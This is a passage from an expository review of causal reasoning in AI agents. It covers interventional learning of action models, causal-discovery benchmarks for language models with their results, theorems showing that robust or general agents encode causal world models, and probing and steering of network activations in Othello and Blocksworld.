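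These results are compatible with the hierarchy theorem, which limits what one can learn about interventions on a system by observing it. The recordings contained interventions and their results. The network learned a procedure from them, then learned the facts about each new graph by intervening on it. The expert's choices depended only on results available to the network. If the expert had acted on private knowledge, that knowledge would have been a confounder.

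Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs were small and had no loops, that there were few possible experiments, and that the network's inputs and outputs fitted the number of variables. They leave open whether the method would work in practice without these simplifications. They also expect systems that act during training to learn more robust strategies than systems that learn only from recordings.

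### Asking a planning agent what its actions do

A classical planner needs preconditions and effects for every action. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, describe a program that learns these preconditions and effects by querying an agent that can act in a simulator. The program needs the names of the agent's actions and a list of facts that the user understands, but not the agent's code. Each query contains a starting state and a plan, and the answer gives the number of steps the agent could carry out and the state it ended in.

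Their example is a robot whose only action is to drive a truck from a source to a destination. One query places truck t1 at location l1 and proposes this plan:

1. drive(t1, l1, l2)
2. drive(t1, l2, l3)
3. drive(t1, l2, l1)

Suppose all three locations are painted blue. The robot reports that it completed two steps and that the truck is at l3. The final state shows that driving puts the truck at the destination and removes it from the source. Step 3 failed although step 2 had worked. The only relevant difference is that the truck was no longer at the source, so being at the source is a precondition for driving.

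A program learning only from records of these successful trips might conclude that a truck can leave only from a blue location. The questioning program can test this by starting the truck somewhere not blue. If the robot drives off, the colour is irrelevant. Some programs that learn from records instead discard any supposed precondition that no action can change, but Verma and Srivastava point out that this fails if the robot can also paint. Records can also leave out true conditions. If every recorded trip stays within one city, the records don't show whether a truck may drive to another.

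Verma and Srivastava prove that their method finds all the true causal relations and no false ones. The proof assumes that the rules stay the same, that the program can observe every fact, and that each action has only one possible result. The method also relies on the simulator being accurate. If someone rewired the corridor but the simulator still contained the old wiring, the program would learn the old action model.

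### Predicting correctly with most of the graph missing

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested language models in a fictional laboratory where they could run experiments. Each episode has a new hidden structural causal model that determines how a crystal's properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. The language model receives some earlier measurements and can then adjust properties of one crystal. It then has to predict a second crystal's frequency from that crystal's other properties. It also writes down the causal arrows it has inferred and an equation for the frequency.

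The adjustments are soft interventions. They change a property's baseline, but the property's causes still add their usual contributions.

The main test used 50 graphs of each size. The models got two earlier measurements and could make 8 adjustments on three-variable graphs, rising to 24 on seven-variable graphs. GPT-5.2 ran at a high reasoning setting.

| Variables | GPT-5.2, frequency correct | GPT-5.2, F1 for arrows | GPT-5-mini, frequency correct | GPT-5-mini, F1 for arrows |
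|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 90% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.96 | 48% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.91 | 18% | 0.70 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.84 | 24% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 64% | 0.75 | 16% | 0.52 |

Both scores fall as the graphs grow, but they can also move in opposite directions. The researchers varied the evidence available to GPT-5.2 on the graphs with six variables:

| Evidence | Frequency correct | Proposed arrows that were right | True arrows found | F1 |
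|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 measurements | 90% | 99% | 32% | 0.47 |
| 20 measurements | 92% | 100% | 32% | 0.47 |
| 5 measurements and up to 20 adjustments | 80% | 89% | 78% | 0.80 |

Observation was enough to predict the second crystal's frequency because the frequency depends on some of the other properties and affects none of them. A model can fit an equation for the frequency to the measurements, then insert the second crystal's other properties, which are all visible. This requires only the arrows into the frequency, and GPT-5.2 found all of those from measurements alone. It missed the arrows between the other properties, but the prediction does not need them, and observations often cannot determine their direction. Adjusting a property shows which others respond, which reveals many of the missing arrows.

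It is less clear why the adjustments lowered accuracy, since accuracy was 90% with the same five measurements alone. It was also lower with a budget of 5 adjustments (74%) and 10 adjustments (72%), so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 was slightly less reliable at identifying the frequency equation when it also had results from adjustments. These extra results may have complicated the task.

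The missing arrows matter when the task is to change the frequency. Suppose the frequency equals twice the temperature plus three times the conductivity, and each extra degree lowers the conductivity by one unit. A model with only the frequency equation can predict every crystal's frequency from its measured properties. To raise the frequency, a planner using it might raise the temperature by 10 degrees, for a predicted gain of 20. But the conductivity falls by 10, which subtracts 30, so the frequency drops by 10.

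A model can also identify most of the arrows in a causal graph and still fail the task. When the researchers replaced the linear equations in the four-variable graphs with quadratic ones, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, while its F1 score for identifying arrows fell only from 0.79 to 0.74. It still found most of the causes but could not accurately estimate their strength.

Yang and colleagues describe adjustments without earlier measurements as weak for both accuracy and graph recovery. GPT-5.2's accuracy on four-variable graphs does not fit this description, since it predicted 98% to 100% of the frequencies. Its F1 was between 0.22 and 0.32 for arrows overall and almost as low for arrows into the frequency. A model could hardly predict nearly every frequency without having learned which variables determine it, so many of the written hypotheses were probably incomplete. The low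 F1 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 could not learn the graph from experiments alone.

GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable graphs rose from 48% to 90% when it received results from well-chosen experiments instead of choosing its own, but the F1 score of its graphs fell from 0.79 to 0.73. When it chose its own experiments, it tended to stop too early. It left about half its adjustments unused, even in episodes it failed, and its final hypothesis in those episodes often conflicted with data it had already collected. Adding one step in which it checked the hypothesis against those data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

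### Rules that fit the evidence but fail on the next experiment

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) requires language models to state every causal mechanism exactly. Each variable is either on or off, and the model sees tables produced by hidden rules under several interventions. It must write a rule for each variable that other variables determine. A program then runs those rules on the interventions the model saw and on new ones. The results below come from 250 problems that did not reveal the causal order of the variables. The models had to answer directly, without tools.

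| System | Fitted all training cases | Also correct on all new cases | Share of fits that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 29.2% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 16.4% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Exact-search program | 90.0% | 53.6% | 59.6% |

In one problem, the hidden rule turned X5 on when "X3 and X6" had the same truth value as "X4 or X7". GPT-5.4 wrote a different rule that agreed with every training case. A new intervention then produced a case with all four inputs off, a combination that never appeared in the training data. Both parts of the hidden rule were false, so X5 should have been on, but GPT-5.4's rule turned it off.

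More than one set of rules can fit the training cases, so such failures are not always errors of reasoning. The exact-search program looks systematically for rules that fit, yet 40% of the fitting sets it found also failed on new cases. To test the effect of this ambiguity, Batzoglou added training interventions to 100 of the problems until none of the known alternatives fitted. Every language-model rule set that fitted the training cases then got all the new cases right. The models still often failed to find rules that fitted, and failed more often when the causal order was hidden.

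GPT-5.4 usually identified most of the causes. Its F1 for arrows on the 250 problems was 0.89, but it found the complete set of arrows in only 28% of them. In one problem, it used X1 as an input to X2, although X1 was an effect of X2. It solved that problem when the prompt included the order.

Models did better when they started from a correct set of rules. On 100 matched problems with the order hidden, GPT-5.4 working from scratch wrote rules that fitted the training cases 62% of the time. When it was given rules that fitted, 84% of the time it wrote a different set that also fitted and an intervention that would tell the two apart.

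### Recognising that the data cannot answer

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests models as data analysts. Each model reads a story that describes the causal relations, analyses a table of data with ordinary programming tools, and either estimates an effect or reports that the effect cannot be determined. Some variables appear only through noisy measurements. Because the story states the causal graph, recovering the graph tests reading rather than causal discovery, and every model did this almost perfectly.

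In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. This property is a hidden confounder, so the graph and the data do not determine the average effect of irrigation. Using the subsidy to determine that effect would require an extra assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The most common reasoning error in the tests was claiming that an effect could be determined when the graph did not allow it, usually by relying on a variable like the subsidy.

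The overall score combines wrong decisions, numerical errors and errors in lists of variables. Lower is better, and scores can exceed 1. Leban and colleagues tested twelve models three times each on a realistic exam with 100 tasks and a hard one with 200. These are the averages for seven of them:

| Model | Realistic exam, score | Realistic exam, decisions correct | Hard exam, score | Hard exam, decisions correct |
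|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 96.1% | 0.73 | 90.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27 | 72.8% | 0.56 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 78.7% | 0.96 | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 73.5% | 0.64 | 83.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29 | 68.6% | 0.63 | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 81.0% | 1.42 | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 59.2% | 1.59 | 47.4% |

The ranking of the top models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's three runs on the realistic exam scored from 0.16 to 0.30, a range that includes the average scores of the next four models in the table. Safety refusals affected Claude Fable 5.1's results on that exam. For the hard exam, the researchers removed scenes that triggered such refusals.

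GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions on both exams but came fourth on the hard one because its *intervals*, the ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, were poor. All the models' intervals missed the true value too often. In three quarters of the misses, the model's estimate was good but its interval was too narrow. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

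### Exposing a wrong causal model in a deployed planner

A planner's success rate may not reveal errors in its causal graph. If its task needs only one equation, as the frequency prediction did, it can succeed repeatedly with most of the arrows missing. Comparing the planner's prediction for every variable with what happens after each action would be more informative. In the crystal example, a planner that raises the temperature and predicts no change in conductivity has missed an arrow. The comparison would reveal this the first time, even if the goal did not depend on conductivity. This method needs sensors for variables that the task does not use, but no extra experiments.

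A new goal can expose errors that don't affect routine work. Suppose a corridor robot has always turned on the power to open the door but has wrongly inferred that lighting the lamp also opens it. Its usual plan keeps working. If someone asks it to light the lamp while keeping the door shut, it will report that this is impossible, although it could turn off the power and clip a battery to the lamp.

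Some errors appear only in rare combinations, as with GPT-5.4's rule for X5. Twenty switches have more than a million combinations of settings, too many to try in a working building. Testers can instead ask for a second causal model that fits all the data so far and an experiment on which the two models disagree. They can run that experiment in a simulator if it reproduces the relevant mechanisms, and otherwise on the real system if it is safe. If the planner relies on a language model, asking it whether the data settle the question is a weaker check, because the models in CausalDS often answered when they should have abstained.

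## Whether acting well under change requires a causal model

A planner can do routine work with most of its causal graph missing or wrong. It is less obvious whether a planner could cope with every change without a causal model, for example by learning a large set of good habits. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, the choices of an agent that copes with every change contain enough information for an observer to work out a causal model.

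Suppose a robot can reach a room by a corridor or by the stairs. Taking the corridor is worth 1 if its door is open and 0 if it is shut, while taking the stairs is always worth 0.6. The robot can see a lamp but not the door. On ordinary days, the door is open with probability 0.82 when the lamp is on and 0.18 when the lamp is off, so the robot should take the corridor if the lamp is on and the stairs if it is off.

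Now someone clips a battery to the lamp and tells the robot. If the power switch controls both the lamp and the door, the door is open with probability 0.5 and the stairs are better. If the lamp opens the door through a relay, the probability is still 0.82 and the corridor is better. Both wirings fit the log, but they require different choices after this change. A robot that reliably makes the right choice therefore shows an observer which wiring the building has.

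### The task and the changes

In Richens and Everitt's setting, the environment is a set of variables linked by a causal graph that includes every confounder. The agent observes some or none of the variables and makes one choice. It then receives a *utility*, a number that depends on the choice and on some of the variables. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the highest possible expected utility. A robot that still relies on the lamp after someone has fitted the battery takes the corridor, which has an average utility of 0.5, instead of the stairs, which have 0.6, so its regret is 0.1.

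The theorem covers changes called *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. Setting the lamp to lit, reversing the lamp's state, and adding five degrees to a temperature are all local interventions. Making the lamp's state depend on the door's is not, because it involves a second variable. It would also create a loop if the lamp already affected the door. An observer who is trying to find the causal graph can define local interventions without already knowing it.

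A *mixture* is a random choice among several local interventions, with fixed probabilities. For example, someone might bolt the door on 30% of days and leave it alone on the rest. The agent knows these probabilities but not what happened on a given day. The observer can also hide some of the agent's usual observations.

The result also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment. If the stairs were always best, no one could learn anything about the door from the robot's choices. The other assumption is that the agent's choice does not affect any variable that affects the utility.

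The theorem states that under these assumptions, for almost all tasks, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility. These include variables the agent never observes and variables that matter only because the agent uses them as evidence, like the lamp.

As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost all" leaves out a set of measure zero. One exception is a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average. If the utility is the sum of that outcome and a number that depends on the choice, changing the variable does not affect expected utility, so the agent's choices give no information about the variable.

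### Reading a probability from the point where the choice flips

The proof depends on one calculation, which needs only a single binary variable: whether the door is open, which has probability p. Suppose the robot cannot see the lamp and chooses its route optimally. The observer knows the utilities of the two routes but not p.

Suppose the power is on, so p is 0.9. The robot takes the corridor, so the observer learns only that p is at least 0.6. To find the exact value, the observer mixes two interventions. With probability q the door stays as it is, and with probability 1 − q someone bolts it shut. The corridor is now worth q × p, and the stairs are still worth 0.6.

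When q is 0, the robot takes the stairs, and when q is 1, it takes the corridor. The best choice flips where the two routes are worth the same:

q × p = 0.6

The observer tries different values of q and finds that the robot switches at q = 2/3. Dividing 0.6 by 2/3 gives p = 0.9, so the observer can work out p without looking at the door.

The general formula for the flip point is

q* = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₀)

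Here Δ₁ is the expected advantage of one choice over the other under the intervention of interest, and Δ₀ is its advantage when the observer fixes every variable. In the example, the corridor's advantage is Δ₁ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 with the door left alone and Δ₀ = 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 with the door bolted, so q* = 1/1.5 = 2/3. The observer knows Δ₀ from the utility function, so they can calculate Δ₁ from the flip point and then the unknown probability from Δ₁.

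To find the arrows into the door, the observer repeats this for every setting of the other variables. With the power on, p is 0.9 whether the lamp is lit or dark. With the power off, the robot prefers the stairs from the start, so the observer mixes in an intervention that props the door open instead of bolting it. The robot's choice then flips at q = 4/9, which gives p = 0.1, again for either state of the lamp. The power therefore affects the door directly, and the lamp does not.

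The observer then works backwards to the causes of the door. Let s be the probability that the power is on. If nobody touches the power, the door is open with probability 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). Mixing in a propped-open door puts the flip at q = 0.8, so this probability is 0.5, which gives s = 0.5. Each step has only one unknown because earlier steps supply the other numbers.

This robot ignores the lamp, so how the lamp responds to the power does not affect the robot's utility, and the robot's choices carry no information about that mechanism. If the robot watches the lamp, the mechanism matters because it determines how strongly a lit lamp suggests that the door is open. The proof recovers the mechanism by hiding every observation except the lamp.

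### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Real agents make mistakes, so suppose the robot's regret never exceeds 0.05. It may then take either route whenever they differ by no more than that. With the power on, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.61 and q = 0.72. An observer who uses the same formula gets a value of p between 0.83 and 0.98 instead of exactly 0.9.

Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in each recovered probability grows at most in proportion to the regret. Every arrow in the recovered graph is real, but weak causes can be missing because the observer includes an arrow only when the difference it makes is too large to be an error.

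They also prove the converse, that an agent with the true causal model can calculate the best policy for every soft intervention and any utility function over the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. Ceriscioli and Mohan's work on causal POMDPs also goes from a causal model to a plan.

To test the recovery method, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with two choices and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that chose optimally, except that it picked at random whenever the worse choice was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two choices, the method correctly identified which variable caused the other in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

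The simulation supports the extraction method, but it isn't evidence that trained systems contain causal models, because the researchers calculated the agent's choices from the true environment and there were only two possible graphs.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train a robust agent. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt to changed environments involves a hidden causal discovery problem, so an agent still needs experiments or extra assumptions.

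Researchers studying how to transfer knowledge between environments had already asked what causal knowledge an agent needs, but only for agents whose background assumptions take the form of a causal graph. Neural networks can also exploit other regularities, so it remained unclear whether they need causal knowledge. The new proof places no conditions on how the agent works or how it learned.

### When actions change the environment

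The robot's choice of route doesn't affect the door, which fits Richens and Everitt's assumption that choices have no effect on the environment. This assumption suits tasks such as prediction and classification. Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where the patients have already received a new treatment. If the doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment, then to keep regret low, the doctor needs a good approximation of how the treatment affects hidden diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

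The assumption excludes most planning. A robot turns on the power to change the door, and every action in Blocksworld changes where the blocks are or what the hand is holding.

The proof also relies heavily on the choice having no effect on the door. The same unknown probability p then applies to both routes, so a flip gives one equation with one unknown. If the robot instead chooses between two switches, each may open the door with its own unknown probability. A single flip then gives one equation with two unknowns, and the observer needs further comparisons to separate them.

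Richens and Everitt expected the result could be extended to such cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that it can. *Mediation* here means that the agent's actions affect its environment, as when a factory robot moves around, uses tools and transforms products. The paper also gives an algorithm that extracts causal knowledge from optimal policies and can start from any causal knowledge the observer already has.

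The paper demonstrates the algorithm on single-agent and multi-agent tasks. Under some conditions, one robust agent's policies are enough to recover the full causal model, from which an observer can derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment. The paper also shows how to apply the results to POMDPs. The theorem now covers agents that plan, but only if they can adapt to distribution shifts.

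### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent can also be flexible by achieving new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem for this ability in *General agents contain world models*. A *world model* is a representation that can be used to predict the results of actions. In their paper, it gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

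They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes the state completely, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and then turning on the dishwasher in the next step. The number of sub-goals is its *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time.

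The proof replaces mixed interventions with a kind of bet. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability p, and the robot can reset the door between attempts. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Start by turning left, then press the button 50 times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Start by turning right, then press the button 50 times, with the door opening more than k times.

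The robot's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. It should turn right when k is small and left when k is large. An optimal robot switches when k reaches the median number of openings. If p is 0.5, the median is 25, and dividing by 50 gives the observer the correct probability. The observer needs only the robot's first move for each k, so the robot never has to press the button. The first move counts as one sub-goal and each of the 50 attempts adds two, so the goal has a depth of 101.

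For an agent that can achieve goals up to depth n with failure rate δ, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, this is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Raising the failure rate to 0.5 gives √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The table gives the bound for P = 0.5 at two depths:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.99 |
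|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.07 |

A bound of 0.71 is useless, because a probability can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5. But at the greater depth, even an agent that succeeds 1% as often as the best possible policy determines the probability to within 0.07.

The bound is often loose, because it has to hold for every probability and depth. In the button example with a failure rate of 0.5, the robot can switch only between k = 23 and k = 27. The observer's estimate is therefore between 0.46 and 0.54, an error of at most 0.04.

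The bound is zero when an action has only one possible result, because P is then 0 or 1. In Blocksworld, an agent that met the theorem's conditions would therefore determine the effects of every action exactly. For rare results, however, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If a door jams on 1% of attempts, the bound at depth 101 with no failures is about 0.014. An agent could therefore meet the standard without having learned anything about the jam, even if the jam is dangerous.

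Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then recovered a world model from each agent's choices. The average error in the probabilities was:

| Maximum goal depth used | Trained on 500 steps | Trained on 10,000 steps |
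|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none of them met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model from the agents with more training, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in a simple environment. But the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment doesn't show that a system built without a world model would acquire one.

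Deeper goals hardly helped with the agents trained on 500 steps, probably because these agents' own models were inaccurate and deeper goals only recover the same inaccurate model more precisely. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. In principle, one could use the procedure to discover that a robot is still planning with a model of last week's wiring.

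### Why immediate goals reveal so little

The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly without having learned any transition probability.

Suppose a robot's goal is to open a door immediately, and it can press one of two buttons. It only has to know which button is more likely to work. It presses the left button whether the probabilities are 0.9 for the left and 0.2 for the right, or 0.6 and 0.5, so an observer can't distinguish these cases from the robot's choice. The proof uses an even simpler case, in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability.

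This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, where the agent also makes only one choice, because the observer there can vary the environment to find the exact mixture at which two choices become equally good. In a fixed environment, the long goals serve the same purpose by making the robot compare k with the number of successes it can expect.

### What a model of one's own actions leaves out

The world model in the 2025 theorem covers the effects of the agent's own actions in a fixed environment. It need not include the mechanisms that produce those effects.

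The corridor could be wired in two ways, with every part reliable in both. In one, the power switch controls the lamp and the door separately. In the other, the switch lights the lamp, and the light triggers a relay that opens the door almost at once. If the robot's only relevant action is flipping the switch, the two corridors have the same transition probabilities, since flipping the switch on always leaves the lamp lit and the door open. A robot with the correct world model can achieve any goal equally well in both.

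After someone removes the bulb, the switch still opens the door in the first corridor but not in the second, and nothing in the robot's world model distinguishes the two corridors. Richens and colleagues argue that when any two variables change in the same time step, the model is compatible with a causal arrow in either direction for almost all transition probabilities. They conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

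A robot that could clip a battery to the lamp would have a more informative world model, because the battery would open the door only in the corridor with the relay. The model covers as many interventions as the agent has actions. It also depends on the agent observing every variable, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about variables it cannot observe.

The 2025 theorem therefore does not guarantee that an agent will pass the mechanism test for structural understanding. An agent that satisfies the theorem's assumptions can solve new tasks in a corridor it knows and still fail when an electrician changes the wiring. The 2024 theorem and its extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan concern changes of mechanism, but they require the agent to cope with a much wider range of conditions.

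### Whether a lookup table would count

One objection is that the theorems prove less than the papers' titles suggest. Suppose an agent only looks up its choices in a huge table that lists a good choice for every combination of change and observation. This agent would meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem, since a fine enough grid of mixtures keeps the regret small. An observer could extract a causal model from its choices, although the agent does no causal reasoning and nothing in the table represents a door or a switch.

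The theorem's conclusion is true of the table, so the table is not a counterexample. Its entries contain the same information as a causal model, and the extraction procedure starts with no knowledge of the causal graph or its probabilities. Whoever filled in the table needed a causal model or the results of a great many experiments. But the objection does limit what "learned a causal model" can mean. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

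The table is too large to be a plausible account of a real agent. A binary variable has four local interventions, counting the option of leaving it alone. Twenty such variables have 4²⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, before counting mixtures of interventions. If no variable has more than two direct causes, a causal model of the same system needs at most 80 probabilities. An agent that has met only a tiny fraction of the combinations and chooses well in the rest can't be looking up stored answers. It must have a more compact way of producing them, though the theorem doesn't identify it. Finding out whether a network computes with a causal model requires evidence from inside the network.

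Richens and Everitt point out that the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as one that gives the same response in every state, so the theorem does not show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often summarise it that way. Richens and Everitt's own theorem rules out the trivial case, because it concludes that an observer can recover the environment's actual probabilities.

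The 2025 paper goes further and concludes that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. In machine learning, *model-free* methods train a policy directly, without a separate component that predicts what will happen. The theorem rules out general competence without the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that model-free methods fail. A network trained this way could satisfy the theorem's conditions, in which case its policy would contain a world model that nobody designed.

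### Relearning after every change

The 2024 theorem uses only the policies an agent ends up with after each change, however it arrives at them. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who adjusts to a changed population by trying treatments at random to see which relieve symptoms. This doctor could start with no causal knowledge and relearn the best treatment from scratch each time. An observer who collected the resulting policies could still recover the causal model. The information would come from the doctor's experiments after each change, and the doctor might never have all of it at once.

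For this reason, Richens and Everitt's claim about what agents must have learned concerns agents that adapt without retraining. Such an agent gets a description of the change and must act on what it already knows. A fair test of a robot would therefore give it no practice after the rewiring. If it succeeds only after an hour of trial and error, it may have learned the new wiring during that hour.

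Knowing what has changed makes the task easier than the one most robots face. This strengthens the theorem, because an agent that can cope with unannounced changes can also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement. But a robot could fail after an unannounced change because it didn't notice it, even if it could have used its causal model to work out what to do.

### What success and failure in real tests imply

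No real system is known to keep its regret low under all mixtures of local interventions on every relevant variable, and no finite set of tests could establish that one does. The theorems therefore don't imply that any particular robot or language model contains an accurate causal model. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with only some of these interventions to have learned part of the causal structure, but their proof covers only agents that cope with the full set.

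A successful test rules out only the models that would have required a different choice. When the robot takes the stairs after someone fits the battery to the lamp, its behaviour fits any model in which the door is open with probability below 0.6. This rules out the relay, which would make the probability 0.82, but the robot might still put it at 0.3 instead of 0.5. Finding the exact value takes many tests with different mixtures, near the 0.6 threshold where the choice changes.

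The theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model will do badly under at least one change, but doing badly doesn't prove that an agent lacks a good model. A robot may know the wiring and still misread the lamp, plan poorly or drop the battery. Richens and colleagues note that their method can underestimate what an agent knows because planning errors may hide an accurate world model.

An agent can also have learned only part of the causal structure. A robot that wrongly believes the lamp also opens the door still chooses correctly when someone changes the power, and fails only when someone lights the lamp by hand. The failure shows that the robot's model is wrong about the lamp or that the robot didn't use the model properly, but calling it a lack of causal understanding would ignore what the robot got right. Further tests with the power fixed could help show whether the problem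 is the model or how the robot used it.

Extracting a complete model from a real agent would take a very large number of queries. The 2025 experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the method has to query the agent separately about each one, usually several times. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for this. Richens and colleagues hope that observers will one day use extracted models to check the plans of capable agents for safety, but they acknowledge that this will require more scalable algorithms.

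## What models represent internally when they plan

The theorems about robust agents don't establish how an agent arrives at its choices, but researchers can study this in a neural network by examining its internal computations. A language model passes each token (a word or part of one) through a series of *layers*, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have two main tools for relating these numbers to facts about a problem, such as which block is on top of which.

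### Reading a variable and changing it

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict some variable from a network's activations. If a probe of a robot's network accurately predicts whether the door is open in new cases, the activations contain information about the door. *Steering* means changing the activations while the network runs and observing the effect on its output.

Only steering is an intervention. A successful probe establishes a correlation, like the one between the lamp and the door in the robot's log, and a network can carry information that it never uses. After task scrubbing, for example, a classifier could still recover the task from the robot policies' image features, although those features no longer determined what the robot did. If researchers change the activations to represent a shut door, and the robot's plan then begins with a trip to the power switch,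 that is evidence that the network uses the representation.

Steering also has to meet the conditions for an intervention. The main risk is that the change affects the output other than through the representation being tested. A large change to the activations may disrupt the network, for example, so researchers compare steering with a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

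### A board inside a move predictor

The best-known use of both tools is on the board game Othello. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to produce a legal next move from a list of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and 5.17% of the time for one trained on about 112,000 championship games.

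Memorization can't explain the first result. Of the four possible opening moves, the researchers chose one and removed every game that began with it. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A *linear* probe, which only multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A more flexible probe got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer of the network trained on random games, compared with about 26% for an untrained one. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that linear probes do work on the same network if they are trained to predict whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent.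 The first linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the disc's colour instead.

In the steering experiment, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The network made 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if its predictions had not responded to the change. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to choose moves, even for boards that its training could not have included.

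Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that the models also learn the layout of the board.

### Blocksworld in twenty vocabularies

An Othello network learns one fixed set of rules from millions of games, but a model solving a renamed planning problem has to work out what the words mean while it reasons. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo et al., 2026) studies how QwQ-32B, an open model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, does this. The model solved 96% of 300 four-block Blocksworld problems with ordinary names but only about a third with Mystery Blocksworld names, even though it wrote more than four times as much reasoning.

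The researchers also made 19 new vocabularies for the same problems. These are the results for ten of the twenty:

| Theme | Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| Dark magic | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| Mysticism | illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
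| Invented words | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| Cooking | chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| Law | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| Handling objects | release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| Gardening | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| Opening and closing | open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

When random strings replaced the usual Blocksworld names, QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld and translated the strings back, using about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers did not see it recognise Blocksworld under the other replacement names. They suspect that its training data contained a similar version, and they left the random strings out of their analysis of the activations.

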